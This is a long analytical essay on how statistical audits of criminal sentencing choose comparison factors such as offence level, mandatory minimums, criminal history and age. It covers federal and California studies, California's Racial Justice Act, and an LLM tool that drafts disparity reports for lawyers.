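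The 4.7% is probably too low as a measure of how judges treat Black men. Suppose a white man gets probation and a similar Black man gets four months in prison. The length analysis includes the Black man's short term but leaves out the white man, which lowers the Black average. The Commission also divided prison terms into bands and found a gap of 6.8% for terms of up to 18 months, 1.3% for terms of 18 to 60 months, and slightly shorter terms for Black men above that. But grouping people by the sentence they received adjusts for the outcome. If bias raises a Black man's sentence from 17 months to 20, he moves into the next band, where his sentence is one of the shortest and lowers the Black average.

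The list of factors is more contentious. It includes the presumptive sentence, the final offence level, the criminal history category, any mandatory minimum, cooperation with prosecutors and a record of violence. A gun can enter the prison-length model through a higher offence level, a higher guideline range, a mandatory minimum and a separate weapon indicator. The indicator alone is associated with prison terms about 25% longer, after the other adjustments.

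The list also includes whether the judge went below the guideline range without a government request. Prison terms in those cases were about 39% shorter than in otherwise similar cases. Going below the range is part of choosing the sentence, so this variable describes the outcome. If judges do it more often for white men, adjusting for it removes that favouritism from the measured racial gap.

The Commission kept a new variable if it was statistically significant and improved the model's fit. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues reject fit as a reason for including a factor. A mediator often improves fit because it is so close to the sentence in the causal chain, so choosing factors by fit tends to select those most likely to hide discrimination. The 2023 model also changed four variables and added six, so the fall from 19.1% to 13.4% may reflect a change in the courts, the new model or both.

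Defence advocates have criticised the Commission's studies for both the factors they omit and the factors they include. The Commission had claimed that the racial gap had grown since *Booker*, and used this claim to ask Congress to give the guidelines more weight. The Federal Defenders responded in a fact sheet that the analysis left out important legally relevant factors and that small changes of method produce very different results. The Justice Roundtable's *USSC Report on Racial Disparity Is Flawed and Being Misused* (2018) objected to factors that were included, citing repeated findings that prosecutors bring certain severe charges, including the separate gun charge, against eligible Black defendants more often than against eligible white ones. The Commission's method builds that difference into the presumptive sentence, so it no longer counts as disparity.

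These complaints can both be true, because a model can omit some relevant facts and include some tainted ones. The Commission acknowledges that it had no readily available data on charging and plea bargaining, and doesn't try to identify the cause of the gaps.

### Starting from the arrest

Rehavi and Starr supplied some of the missing data by linking the records of the US Marshals, federal prosecutors, the courts and the Sentencing Commission to follow 36,659 men from arrest to sentence. All were Black or white US citizens whose cases reached federal prosecutors in fiscal years 2006 to 2008. The main sample covers violent, property, weapons and regulatory offences, and leaves out drug cases because the charging data don't record drug quantities.

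They sorted arrests into 134 offence types and estimated how much longer Black men's sentences were, adjusting for more facts in each successive estimate. They counted any outcome without prison, including a dismissed case, as one month, and compared medians so that a few very long sentences wouldn't dominate the result.

| What the analysis adjusts for | Black men's median sentence as a multiple of white men's |
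|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.06 |
| Arrest offence, and whether the investigation had several targets | 1.40 |
| The same, plus criminal history | 1.14 |
| The same, plus age, education and court district | 1.09 |
| The same, plus whether the first charges carried a mandatory minimum | 1.04 |

Controlling for arrest offence and criminal history removes most of the raw gap. A gap of about 9% remains, and adjusting for mandatory minimum charges removes more than half of it. Among comparable men, 12.4% of Black men and 7.5% of white men faced such a charge. Rehavi and Starr probably missed many of these charges, because they assumed there was no mandatory minimum whenever the court's data were unclear. When they used the Commission's more reliable record of minimums at the time of sentencing, the remaining gap fell to about 3% and was no longer statistically significant.

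Rehavi and Starr conclude that the sentencing gap between Black and white men in federal courts arises largely when prosecutors choose the charges. Mandatory minimums are clearly legally relevant, since judges usually must apply them. But an auditor who adjusted for them on that ground would report that these courts treat Black and white men almost alike.

Their result also conflicts with the Commission's account of where the gap arises. After adjusting for the facts at arrest, they found no racial difference in the chance of going to prison, and the whole gap was in the length of the term. Both findings may be true, because the samples cover different years and types of crime. The baselines may also matter, because adjusting for the guideline range removes any disparity that charging has already added to the length of the sentence. This makes the decision whether to imprison look relatively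 more important.

Black men may have committed more serious versions of the same arrest offence, which could explain some of the gap. For about half the sample, Rehavi and Starr had the arresting officers' written notes, and they added indicators for guns, other weapons, injured police officers and similar details. The gap in that group rose only from 5.8% to 6.1%. Notes can still miss things, and officers may describe similar conduct differently depending on the suspect. The real gap is larger than 9% if officers exaggerate the offences of Black suspects, and smaller if they play them down. Rehavi and Starr think exaggeration is more likely, given earlier research on policing.

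Adding drug and child pornography cases raised the gap to about 13%. The increase may partly reflect the lack of information on drug quantity. The prosecutors' files did record quantities reliably in fiscal years 2001 to 2003, and in those years the average amount seized from people arrested for the same offence did not differ by race.

### The same data with two baselines

Holmes and Feldmeyer (2024), in *Modeling Matters*, tested the two baselines on the Commission's data for 2018 to 2020. They followed racial and ethnic differences from the base offence level to the final one, then ran the same kind of sentencing model with each baseline. Hispanic defendants did better than white defendants when the model adjusted for the base offence level, but worse when it adjusted for the presumptive sentence. They conclude that the two methods aren't interchangeable and that adjusting for the presumptive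 sentence filters out important differences that arise before sentencing.

The measured disparity can change direction depending on which offence level an audit controls for. In a hypothetical example, all defendants start at base level 24 with a clean record. Most Hispanic defendants get three levels off for accepting responsibility and two for a minor role, which takes them to level 19, where they average 36 months. Most white defendants get only the three levels off, which takes them to level 21, where they average 41 months. The few white defendants who reach level 19 average 33 months. Hispanic defendants' sentences are therefore about five months shorter when compared at the base level but three months longer when compared at level 19.

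The auditor has to know whether the extra reductions were accurate to choose between these answers. If the Hispanic defendants were couriers, the reductions were justified and the three-month difference needs explaining. If judges gave the role reduction too freely, part of the five-month difference is due to leniency.

The 2023 study of court districts mentioned earlier shows how much of the gap can depend on these factors. It analysed 518,721 sentences of US citizens from 2006 to 2020. Black defendants' sentences were on average 18.5 months longer than white defendants'. Adjusting for age, sex and education reduced the gap to 12.9 months, and adding the year and whether the defendant pleaded guilty reduced it to 10.3. Adding the defendant's box in the guideline grid reduced it to 5.4 months, and adding mandatory minimums and reductions the government had requested reduced it to 1.9. For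 Hispanic defendants the raw gap was 5.3 months, and the same factors accounted for all of it.

The researchers call the nearly 17 explained months the disparate impact of the system, not proof of fairness, and treat only the unexplained remainder as evidence of possible differential treatment by judges, lawyers and prosecutors. But prosecutors largely control mandatory minimums and government requests for leniency, and adjusting for those two factors moved 3.5 months from the unexplained part to the explained part. If prosecutors treat Black and white defendants differently, as Rehavi and Starr's results suggest, some of those 3.5 months also reflect differential treatment.

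### Estimating the gap in every combination

Pina-Sánchez and colleagues think that the dispute over adjusting for factors that decision-makers influence cannot be settled, because both choices give biased estimates and nobody knows how biased. They propose reporting how much the estimate changes as these factors are added to and removed from the model. They first define direct discrimination precisely as the quantity to estimate and choose a measure of severity. Then they separate factors settled before the decision from those that decision-makers influence, and estimate the gap with different combinations of the latter.

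They applied this to 72,943 federal drug trafficking cases from fiscal years 2020 to 2023. They chose drug cases because there are many and the sentences depend relatively little on things that are hard to measure, such as how dangerous a person is. Only 2.3% of federal drug cases went to trial in 2023, so prosecutors and judges effectively set the sentences together. The study therefore treats them as joint decision-makers. The outcome is months in prison, with probation counted as zero. The model is a negative binomial regression, which suits data with many zeros and a few very large values. Its results are ratios, so 1.09 means sentences 9% longer.

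The basic model adjusts for sex, age, college education, citizenship, the type of drug, whether the case went to trial and whether there were several counts. The full model adds five factors that the researchers consider discretionary or otherwise both useful and risky to adjust for: the final offence level, the criminal history category, detention before trial, a reduction for helping prosecutors, and the court district.

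| Compared with white defendants | Without the five factors | With all five | Middle 95% of 31 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.09 | 1.06 | 1.04 to 1.12 |
| Hispanic defendants | 0.89 | 1.05 | 0.82 to 1.18 |

The 31 models cover every combination of one or more of the five factors. All of them estimate longer sentences for Black defendants than for white defendants. For Hispanic defendants, the basic model estimates sentences 11% shorter than white defendants', and the full model estimates sentences 5% longer. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of Hispanic to white defendants' sentences is 0.88 to 0.91 in the basic model and 1.04 to 1.06 in the full one, so both intervals are narrow and they don't overlap. They measure the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of cases, which is small with 73,000 cases, but not the uncertainty about which factors belong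 in the model.

The classification is open to challenge. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues say that studies of plea bargains should count factors shaped by prosecutors as discretionary, but they leave out the number of counts, which prosecutors choose. They also don't adjust for mandatory minimums. The basic model doesn't fully follow the economists' recommendation, because it omits the base offence level and any other measure of drug quantity. Some of the shift for Hispanic defendants could therefore come from the information about quantity that the final offence level adds, rather than from anything discretionary.

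### Testing for missing facts

Some relevant facts will be missing from the data however an auditor treats the discretionary factors. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues used a sensitivity test to measure how important a missing fact would have to be to explain the gap between Black and white defendants. The test requires a linear model, so they refitted both models to the logarithm of the sentence. This changed the estimated gap from 9% to 15.7% without the five discretionary factors, and from 6% to 6.4% with them. Changing the model therefore raised the estimate without the factors by about 7 percentage points, whereas adding the factors to the original model had lowered it by about 3.

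The test produces a robustness value, *r*, which the statisticians Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett introduced in 2020. Suppose a missing fact accounts for a share *r* of the variation in sentences that the model leaves unexplained, and for the same share of the remaining variation in race. The robustness value is the share at which the missing fact would reduce the estimated gap to zero. It satisfies

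r² / (1 − r) = t² / df

where t is the estimated gap divided by its standard error, and df is roughly the number of cases. The robustness value was 0.041 for the basic model and 0.023 for the full one. By this formula, the basic estimate is about 11 standard errors from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation, yet a missing fact that accounted for about 4% of the leftover variation in both sentence and race would be enough to erase it.

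Pina-Sánchez and colleagues describe the condition on race as a fact being 4.1% more common among Black defendants than white ones, but the actual requirement is stricter. A 0.041 share of variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2, so a fact that half of all defendants have would need to be at least 20 percentage points more common among Black defendants.

Drug quantity is the obvious candidate, since it strongly affects federal drug sentences and could account for much more than 4% of the leftover variation, which makes the test less reassuring. If quantity accounted for 20% of that variation, a racial difference in quantity less than half as large would be enough to erase the gap. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues reply with Rehavi and Starr's finding that the average quantity seized didn't differ by race in 2001 to 2003. They conclude that if Black defendants don't traffic larger quantities,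 or cause death or injury more often, than comparable white defendants, their results can count as evidence of direct discrimination. The condition is reasonable, but the evidence for it is about twenty years older than the sentences, and fentanyl and methamphetamine have since changed the drug trade. The test also addresses only missing facts, so it can't detect post-treatment bias from the facts that the model includes.

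### Shoplifting in England

Pina-Sánchez and colleagues repeated the exercise on 2,116 people sentenced for shoplifting in the magistrates' courts of England and Wales, the lower courts that handle most criminal cases. They compared men with women on whether they received a prison sentence, including a suspended one. The data came from unusually detailed forms that the Sentencing Council asked sentencers to fill in, covering factors such as planning, remorse and steps to treat an addiction. But because the same person chose the sentence and recorded the reasons for it, the researchers classed 20 factors as discretionary.

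Men's odds of a prison sentence were 1.54 times women's without any of those twenty factors and 1.38 times with all of them. The factors allow more than a million combinations, so the researchers drew 100 at random, and 95% of the estimates fell between 1.34 and 1.58. Two factors accounted for most of the spread. Adding previous convictions reduced the estimated gap by 15.2 percentage points, while adding injury to the victim increased it by 3.9. The form counts only the convictions that the magistrate thought relevant, so a biased magistrate could shape the most influential factor.

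They tested for missing facts with an E-value, which serves the same purpose as the robustness value for yes-or-no outcomes. To explain away the smaller estimate, a missing fact would have to make prison 84% more likely and be 84% more common among men. That threshold applies to the best estimate, but the confidence interval goes as low as 1.04, and a missing fact with associations of only about 20% could account for a gap of that size. The data don't record ethnicity, employment or court, so the finding that magistrates treat men more harshly is less secure than the E-value of 1.84 suggests.

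### Reporting a range

Reporting a range instead of one preferred number prevents an auditor from choosing the list of factors that gives the most convenient answer. It also shows whether a result holds for every list, as the gap for Black drug defendants does, or depends entirely on which list is used. Finally, it identifies the factors that need investigating, as it did with previous convictions in England.

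Pina-Sánchez and colleagues describe the range as bounds within which the true effect is likely to lie, but this holds only if the two kinds of bias shift the estimate in opposite directions. In the invented court where 15 Black defendants really had guns, an auditor would report a range of one to seven months, but the true figure would be 9.4. A similar problem could arise in real courts if officials overcharge a group whose conduct is less serious than average.

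Each of the 31 federal models counts equally in the distribution of estimates, including some that few researchers would defend, such as one that adjusts for detention before trial but not for the seriousness of the offence. The distribution therefore doesn't show how probable each estimate is. These partial models help explain why the estimates for Hispanic defendants range from 0.82 to 1.18, while the basic and full models give 0.89 and 1.05. An auditor could reasonably show the range and then say which combinations of adjustments make sense and why.

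Better evidence about the discretionary decisions would narrow the range. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues note that if researchers knew how far prejudice affects a factor such as remorse, they could correct for it. Auditors can look for such prejudice by testing the decision itself. For example, they can test whether officials applied the firearm enhancement equally often to people with the same evidence against them, instead of adjusting for it. Rehavi and Starr did this with mandatory minimum charges. In *Looking Beyond the Sentence*, McGilton and Rizk (2023) measured racial disparities at several stages of federal sentencing from 1999 to 2021, which keeps a gap at one stage from being hidden in the baseline for the next. The Commission's data can support only part of this work because they cover only people already convicted. The rest requires arrest records, prosecutors' files and, for facts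 such as the presence of a gun, a review of the evidence.

For sentencing tools, the choice of baseline can determine an audit's result. JSIN returns the same figures for two men at level 21 with the same criminal history category, even if one is at that level because a judge too readily connected a pistol with the drugs. An auditor who also adjusts for the final offence level will find that the tool treats the two men alike.

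## Criminal history and earlier policing

Most of a defendant's criminal record comes from decisions officials made in earlier cases. Police decided whom to stop, prosecutors decided which arrests to pursue, and other judges chose the sentences. The record also reflects what the defendant did, and nearly every legal system and risk assessment tool uses the record. In Rehavi and Starr's federal study, adjusting for criminal history reduced the racial gap in sentences more than all the later adjustments combined.

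### Why auditors adjust for the record

The federal rule against unwarranted disparities covers only defendants with similar records and conduct. An auditor who directly compared a defendant with six convictions to one with none would therefore count a sentencing difference that follows the statute as unfair.

An auditor who wants to know whether a judge treats Black and white defendants differently has good reason to hold criminal history constant. The judge had no part in the earlier arrests and convictions, so adjusting for them can't hide anything the judge did. Adjusting for a firearm enhancement can, a problem known as post-treatment bias. The argument is weaker where the judge decides which previous convictions are relevant, as English magistrates do.

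Criminal history also helps predict new crimes, and protecting the public is a lawful purpose of sentencing. *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (Skeem and Lowenkamp, 2016) studied a federal tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA). Probation officers use it to decide how closely to supervise people and what help to offer them. It isn't a sentencing tool, and Lowenkamp advised against using it as one without further research.

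Skeem and Lowenkamp matched each Black person with a white person of the same age, sex and type of offence, which gave them a sample of 33,074 people, and followed everyone for at least a year. Police arrested 9% of the Black group and 6% of the white group for a violent offence. The tool ranked people by their risk of violent arrest almost equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.72 for Black people and 0.75 for white people. Criminal history was the best predictor of the tool's five parts, and the only one in which the same score went with about the same rate of rearrest in both groups.

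### How much of the gap it explains

On the PCRA's 18-point scale, Black people in the matched sample averaged 7.37 and white people averaged 6.23. Criminal history accounted for 66% of that difference, or about three-quarters of a point. Employment and education accounted for another 28%, and the other three parts (drug and alcohol problems, social networks and attitudes) accounted for very little.

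In the larger sample of 48,475 people, before matching, the gap was 1.86 points and the share from criminal history rose to 73%. Some of that rise may come from age, because the PCRA counts youth as part of criminal history and the Black people in that sample were younger on average.

The 66% doesn't apply directly to sentencing guidelines, because the PCRA measures criminal history differently. It gives up to three points for the number of earlier arrests, whether or not they led to conviction, and adds points for trouble in prison and for breaking the terms of supervision. Skeem and Lowenkamp cite data on sentencing guidelines in four jurisdictions, where Black offenders' criminal history scores were higher by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average. The difference on the PCRA's criminal history items was about a third of a standard deviation.

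### Unequal records from equal conduct

The federal guidelines base criminal history points mainly on the length of earlier sentences. A prison sentence of more than 13 months adds three points, one of at least 60 days adds two, and most others add one. Two men who committed the same three earlier crimes can therefore be placed in different criminal history categories. If one was sentenced to 12 months each time and the other to 14, the first has six points and is in category III, while the second has nine and is in category IV. At offence level 21, their ranges are 46 to 57 months and 57 to 71 months. An auditor who adjusts for category will compare the second man only with others in category IV, so the 11 months that his longer earlier sentences added to the bottom of his range will not appear as a disparity.

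Unequal policing can have the same effect. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites research showing that the chance of a crime becoming known to police varies significantly with race, sex and age. *Addressing Systemic Bias in Violence Risk Assessment* quotes the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, who considers the reliance on criminal history devastating for African American communities. He argues that it will continue to affect them disproportionately because the racial imbalance in prisons keeps growing.

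Harcourt also calls criminal history a proxy for race. Skeem and Lowenkamp reject the label, but they define a proxy more narrowly than most lawyers do. They would call criminal history a proxy only if race alone predicted violent arrest better, and violent arrest correlates more strongly with criminal history (0.21) than with race (0.05). They call criminal history a mediator instead, and estimate that it accounts for 76% of the association between race and later violent arrest. Harcourt could accept those figures, because past bias in arrests would also make criminal history a mediator.

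The main evidence offered that the tool is fair, a similar link between scores and rearrest in both groups, can also arise when policing is unequal. Suppose police make an arrest for one drug offence in ten in a quiet suburb and two in ten in a heavily policed district. A resident of each place commits ten drug offences over five years and two more the next year. On average, the suburban resident will have one old arrest and 0.2 new ones, and the district resident will have two old arrests and 0.4 new ones. In both places the average number of new arrests is a fifth of the old number, so the record predicts arrest equally well, even though the two people behaved identically and have different records.

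Skeem and Lowenkamp offer three replies to this objection, which they call "bias predicting bias". The first is that criminal history predicted violent arrest about equally well for both races, and police have less discretion over violent crime. This is the most persuasive reply, but it applies only to violence. The second is that the PCRA's other parts improved the predictions after adjustment for criminal history. This shows that the tool measures more than the record, but not that the record is accurate. The third is that similar risk tools predict both self-reported offences and arrests. This shows that records carry real information about conduct, but not that the same score means the same conduct in both groups. A commentary from Marquette Law School raised the further problem that a long record can turn someone into a "usual suspect" for the police.

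Researchers also disagree about whether offending rates differ at all. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Ignacio Cofone and Warut Khern-am-nuai write that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others, and that reliable data exist only on arrests. Skeem and Lowenkamp point to surveys of victims, in which the racial differences match those in arrest records and about 60% of robbery victims describe their attackers as Black. Victim surveys are good evidence about robbery but can't measure drug possession, which has no victim to interview, so an earlier conviction for possession is much weaker ground for an adjustment than one for robbery.

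### Direct and systemic discrimination

The economists Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, define precisely what an audit leaves out when it adjusts for the record. Their decision-maker knows a person's group, g, and a set of other facts, s, called the signal. The decision is A(g, s). Direct discrimination occurs when people with the same signal get different decisions because of their group:

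A(w, s) ≠ A(b, s)

The researcher then has to choose a "qualification", y⁰, which is the respect in which two people count as equally deserving. Writing μ(a; y⁰) for the probability that a person with that qualification receives decision a, total discrimination occurs when that probability differs between the groups:

μ_b(a; y⁰) ≠ μ_w(a; y⁰)

Systemic discrimination is the difference in treatment that would remain if the decision-maker applied the rule used for one group to both groups. It arises because other decisions, such as earlier arrests, left equally qualified people with different signals of their qualifications. In an example from Bohren and colleagues, police discrimination can give equally qualified job applicants different criminal records, and a race-neutral hiring rule will still treat them unequally.

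In a hypothetical court, 100 Black and 100 white defendants have behaved identically in the past. Past policing and court decisions left 60 of the Black defendants and 30 of the white defendants with convictions. Judges now give white defendants 24 months if they have a record and 12 if they don't, and give Black defendants one month more in each case.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap in months |
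|---|---|---|---|
| Same record (direct) | 25 or 13 | 24 or 12 | 1.0 |
| Everyone, under the white defendants' rule (systemic) | 19.2 | 15.6 | 3.6 |
| Everyone, actual sentences (total) | 20.2 | 15.6 | 4.6 |

Adjusting for the criminal record leaves a gap of one month. That figure correctly measures the judges' contribution, but it misses more than three-quarters of the disparity between people who behaved the same way. As Bohren and colleagues point out, if a researcher treats the whole signal, here the criminal record, as the qualification, total and direct discrimination become identical and there is no room for systemic discrimination. Leaving out the record gives the correct total here only because the example assumes equal past conduct. With real data, the unadjusted gap would also include any difference in behaviour.

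People who know that a history is biased don't always correct for it. Bohren and colleagues asked real hiring managers to rate CVs and told them that an earlier study had found discrimination against Black applicants for entry-level jobs. Some CVs with distinctively Black names had the work experience that white applicants typically got, and others had the more limited experience that resulted from the discrimination. The managers rated the first group about the same as CVs with white names, but rated the second group lower by about 20% of a standard deviation, although they knew why the experience was missing.

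### Prosecutors who discount the record

Some prosecutors in North Carolina seem to correct for racial disparities in earlier policing when they weigh a defendant's record. *Prosecutors, Race, and the Criminal Pipeline* (Shaffer, 2023) analysed 336,000 state court records from 2010 to 2019. Black and white defendants without a record went to prison at similar rates. Each additional prior conviction raised the chance of prison by 9.0 percentage points for white defendants but 7.2 points for Black defendants with similar arrest charges and records.

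To find out why, Shaffer linked the cases to a survey that asked 203 prosecutors how much they attributed racial disparities to bias and how much to differences in conduct. The prosecutors who mostly blamed bias accounted for the whole difference. The others imprisoned Black and white defendants with similar files at equal rates. Over the decade, the discount grew mainly for earlier drug and weapon possession convictions, which usually begin with a police stop.

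Shaffer also considers whether prosecutors pursue cases less vigorously when the victim is Black, or whether Black witnesses are less willing to cooperate. If victims are often of the same race as offenders, either could explain part of the discount on convictions for violent and property crimes, but neither fits possession cases well. The link with prosecutors' beliefs also supports Shaffer's account. The 2020 survey took place mostly after the murder of George Floyd, which may have affected prosecutors' answers, though not their past cases.

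The discount can mislead an audit. If the judges in the invented court gave Black defendants with a record 20 months instead of 25, and sentenced Black and white defendants without a record alike, an audit that adjusted for the record would report leniency towards Black defendants. But their average sentence would still be 16.8 months, against 15.6 for white defendants who had behaved identically. Shaffer estimates that treating defendants with similar files equally would have widened the racial gap in North Carolina's 2019 prison rates by 20%.

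Prosecutors' behaviour has also changed over time. Harrington and Shaffer (2025), in *Brokers of Bias in the Criminal System*, studied defendants whose slightly longer records exposed them to mandatory prison, which prosecutors could avoid by reducing the charge. Black defendants were initially less likely than white defendants to get this reduction, but in recent years they were more likely to, according to Shaffer. The police evidence behind a charge also matters. Harrington and Shaffer (2026), in *Learning About Police Bias*, found that introducing police body cameras across North Carolina between 2014 and 2019 reduced Black incarceration rates by 10.5%. Some convictions now on people's records might therefore not exist if the cameras had been introduced earlier.

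### California's Racial Justice Act

Defendants can make little use of these statistics under federal constitutional law. Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer, relied on a study by David Baldus and colleagues. They had found that the odds of a death sentence were about four times as high when the victim was white as when the victim was Black. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected his claim. It held that a defendant must prove that the decision-makers in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose, and that statistical studies alone are not enough.

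California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 rejected the rule from McCleskey v. Kemp that a defendant must prove intentional discrimination, and it did so for the state's own courts. A defendant can now challenge a sentence by showing that it was more severe than those of similarly situated people convicted of the same offence, and that courts in the county more often impose severe sentences for that offence on people of the defendant's race. Similar provisions cover racial disparities in charging and disparities based on the victim's race, which were the pattern in McCleskey's case.

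The Act's definitions are in section 745(h) of California's Penal Code, which *Assembly Bill No. 1071* (2025) amended in October 2025. The bill also has an alternative version of the section, which applies if a related bill, SB 734, became law. People are "similarly situated" if the factors relevant in charging and sentencing are similar, even if not identical. For sentencing, those factors include the ones in the state's court rules and any others that state law and the state and federal constitutions require or permit courts to consider.

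Under section 745(h)(6), a conviction history "may be a relevant factor". If it is, and the defence produces evidence that racial profiling or historically biased policing may have affected that history, the court must consider the evidence. Prosecutors can answer a statistical gap with race-neutral reasons, but under section 745(h)(1) a reason counts only if "implicit, systemic, or institutional bias" has not influenced it. Under the Act, a judge can therefore find that a factor is legally relevant but doesn't justify the gap.

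The section doesn't specify how a judge should use the evidence. A court could compare defendants without regard to their records, give less weight to possession convictions, as some North Carolina prosecutors seem to do, or keep the record and consider how it arose as one more circumstance. As of July 2025, no court had interpreted the rule on biased policing, according to *California's Racial Justice Act and Related Matters* (2025), a staff memorandum for the state's Committee on Revision of the Penal Code.

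Another California law may work against this one. Shaffer notes that the state required all district attorneys to adopt race-blind charging by 2025. A prosecutor who doesn't know a defendant's race can't discount the defendant's record to account for racial profiling, so the correction would have to wait until the case reached a judge.

### Choosing comparable cases in court

As of July 2025, staff of the Committee on Revision of the Penal Code knew of only three statistical claims that a trial court had decided after a full hearing. The successful claim was in *People v. Windom* (2023), where an expert testified that Black people in Contra Costa County were almost 44% more likely to be charged with a gang special circumstance instead of only a gang enhancement, which is less serious. The judge dismissed the special circumstance. In *Decuir and Mims* (2023) and *Jenkins* (2025), the judges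 rejected the experts' methods and faulted the defence for not giving examples of people who had done similar things and faced lighter charges.

In *Mosby v. Superior Court* (2024), an appeal court found that a defendant had enough evidence for a hearing. The defendant had statistics on how often Riverside County prosecutors sought the death penalty by race, and the facts of several cases in which they hadn't sought it against non-minority defendants. The court left open whether statistics alone would be enough. In its findings for the 2025 amendment, the California Legislature responded that it intended statistics to be enough for a hearing, and that they might even prove a violation.

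In *People v. Jimenez* (2025), which concerned murder charges in Santa Clara County, the court rejected a report that had left out available data without explanation. It suggested that future reports start by identifying everyone charged with murder, then those who also faced a special circumstance, and comparing the racial make-up of both groups with that of the general population. Analysts might also need the type of special circumstance, the underlying felony and the facts of the crime. The Committee's account of this guidance doesn't mention criminal history, so the comparisons that are easiest to assemble may not address the question that section 745(h)(6) was written to answer.

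Comparison with the general population is simple but adjusts for very little. The Paper Prisons Initiative, a research project, offers a public tool that calculates how often members of each race are arrested, charged or sentenced relative to their numbers in a county. These rates include every effect of unequal policing, along with any difference in conduct, and users can't adjust them for earlier prison terms.

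### Statistics drafted with a language model

*Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes and tests a tool that lets lawyers adjust for criminal history when they compare racial groups. The tool comes from Redo.io, a non-profit that Komarla founded, and holds records on about 95,000 people in California prisons. A lawyer might select people from Contra Costa County imprisoned for robbery with a firearm enhancement, choose white people as the reference group, and exclude anyone with an earlier violent felony. Ordinary software then calculates an odds ratio, a relative risk (one group's rate divided by the other's) and a chi-square test of whether chance could explain the difference. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini drafts a report from the results. Komarla did not have the language model do the calculations because general-purpose models had scored only 58% on a benchmark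 of statistical and causal reasoning.

For the test, the system wrote 30 reports that varied the county, the sentencing outcome, the ethnic group and the controls for earlier record. People with at least upper-level undergraduate training in statistics scored the reports from 0 to 1, and GPT-5-mini itself scored each one 15 times. The overall average was 0.76 from the people and 0.71 from the model. The reports were weakest on sample size, where the people gave about 0.6 and the model about 0.5, and they often gave the number of cases without explaining what a small number meant for the result. In one comparison of Black and white prisoners on drug crimes, the odds ratio was 0.48, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 to 2.38, so the true difference could have been large in either direction.

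Both sets of evaluators gave a perfect 1.00 for attributing disparities to systemic factors rather than to any group's criminal behaviour. The instructions had told the model to do this, so the score measures whether it followed them. The data can't establish the cause of the disparities because they omit misdemeanours, charges that didn't end in conviction and sentences other than prison. The sample report that Komarla published states that its figures don't show why the gap arose. A prosecutor could use that statement against any report that also attributes the gap to systemic factors.

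Komarla presents being able to change the comparison group quickly as an advantage, since lawyers can respond to objections from a judge or the other side. But it also lets a defense lawyer file whichever definition of a similar record gives the largest gap, and a prosecutor whichever gives the smallest. A judge applying section 745(h)(6) could see how much the gap depends on the convictions that policing is most likely to have shaped if a report gave three figures: one with no adjustment for record, one adjusted for violent convictions only, and one adjusted for all convictions.

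## Age, sex and other traits that predict reoffending

A criminal record, even if officials compiled it unevenly, describes what a person allegedly did. Age and sex don't describe conduct, but both predict reoffending, and many risk assessment tools use them. Calling such a trait "relevant" can mean that a tool may use it as an input or that an auditor may adjust for it when comparing groups. A person can accept one use and reject the other.

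Suppose a 19-year-old and a 45-year-old commit the same burglary and have the same record. Police rearrest young people more often, so an accurate tool will give the 19-year-old a higher risk score. But a judge considering blame may be more lenient with him because he is immature, as the U.S. Sentencing Commission's former policy statement on age allowed. An auditor comparing the sentences of two racial groups has a good reason to adjust for age because judges may lawfully weigh it, but that doesn't show that a tool may count youth against a defendant.

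The choice of adjustment also matters when the tool uses age. For example, a tool might label as high risk half of defendants under 25 and a fifth of older defendants.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 30 of 60 high risk | 15 of 30 high risk | 0 |
| 25 and over | 8 of 40 high risk | 14 of 70 high risk | 0 |
| Everyone | 38% | 29% | 9 points |

If group A receives higher scores only because its members are younger, an auditor who adjusts for age finds no gap. The auditor can correctly conclude that the tool does not respond to group membership itself, even if counting age is wrong. But the auditor can conclude that group A bears no unjustified burden only if youth is an acceptable ground for a high score.

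### The argument from public safety

The argument for using traits that predict reoffending is that they help a court judge the danger of further crimes by the defendant. Courts may protect the public from that danger, so the traits are relevant to the sentence.

Predicting reoffending is a sound starting point, though a risk score has no bearing on how much punishment a burglar deserves. The inference that a sentence based on the score will protect the public is weaker. *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (Starr, 2014) argues that a judge needs to know how a sentence will change the risk, which the tools don't attempt to estimate. Suppose two men each have a 40% chance of reoffending after probation. Prison would lower one man's chance to 30% and raise the other's to 50%, because he would meet more serious offenders there. Both men get the same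 score, but the case for prison is much stronger for the first.

A score also describes a group. Even if researchers know precisely that 60% of people with a certain score reoffend, a court that treated all of them as future offenders would be wrong in 40% of cases.

The law can forbid courts from basing a sentence on a trait even if the trait predicts reoffending well. Race, for example, is associated with rearrest. Starr notes that the drafters of the revised Model Penal Code, an influential template for state criminal law, recommended risk tools that count sex but excluded race on constitutional grounds.

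### Starr's objection

Starr mainly objects that these tools punish people for belonging to a group. She relies on two lines of Supreme Court cases, one about sex and one about poverty.

In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma allowed women to buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state showed that police had arrested 2% of young men and 0.18% of young women for drunk driving, but the Court struck down the law. Starr concludes that a state can't treat men and women differently because of an average difference in their behaviour, even a real one. In *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983), a court had sent a man to prison because he couldn't pay a fine and restitution. Georgia argued that his poverty made him more likely to offend. The Supreme Court rejected this as "lumping him together with other poor persons". Starr sees Georgia's reasoning in tools that add points for unemployment, little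 education or a low income.

Her constitutional argument is strongest against the use of sex and poverty. It is weaker against age because, as she accepts, courts review age classifications leniently. Congress's neutrality rule for the federal guidelines similarly covers sex and socioeconomic status but not age.

| Trait | Congress's rule for the federal guidelines | How courts review laws that classify by it |
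|---|---|---|
| Age | The Commission may use it if relevant | Leniently |
| Sex | Guidelines must be neutral | The state needs an "exceedingly persuasive justification" |
| Poverty | Guidelines must be neutral | Leniently in general, more closely in criminal cases |
| Race | Guidelines must be neutral | Most strictly |

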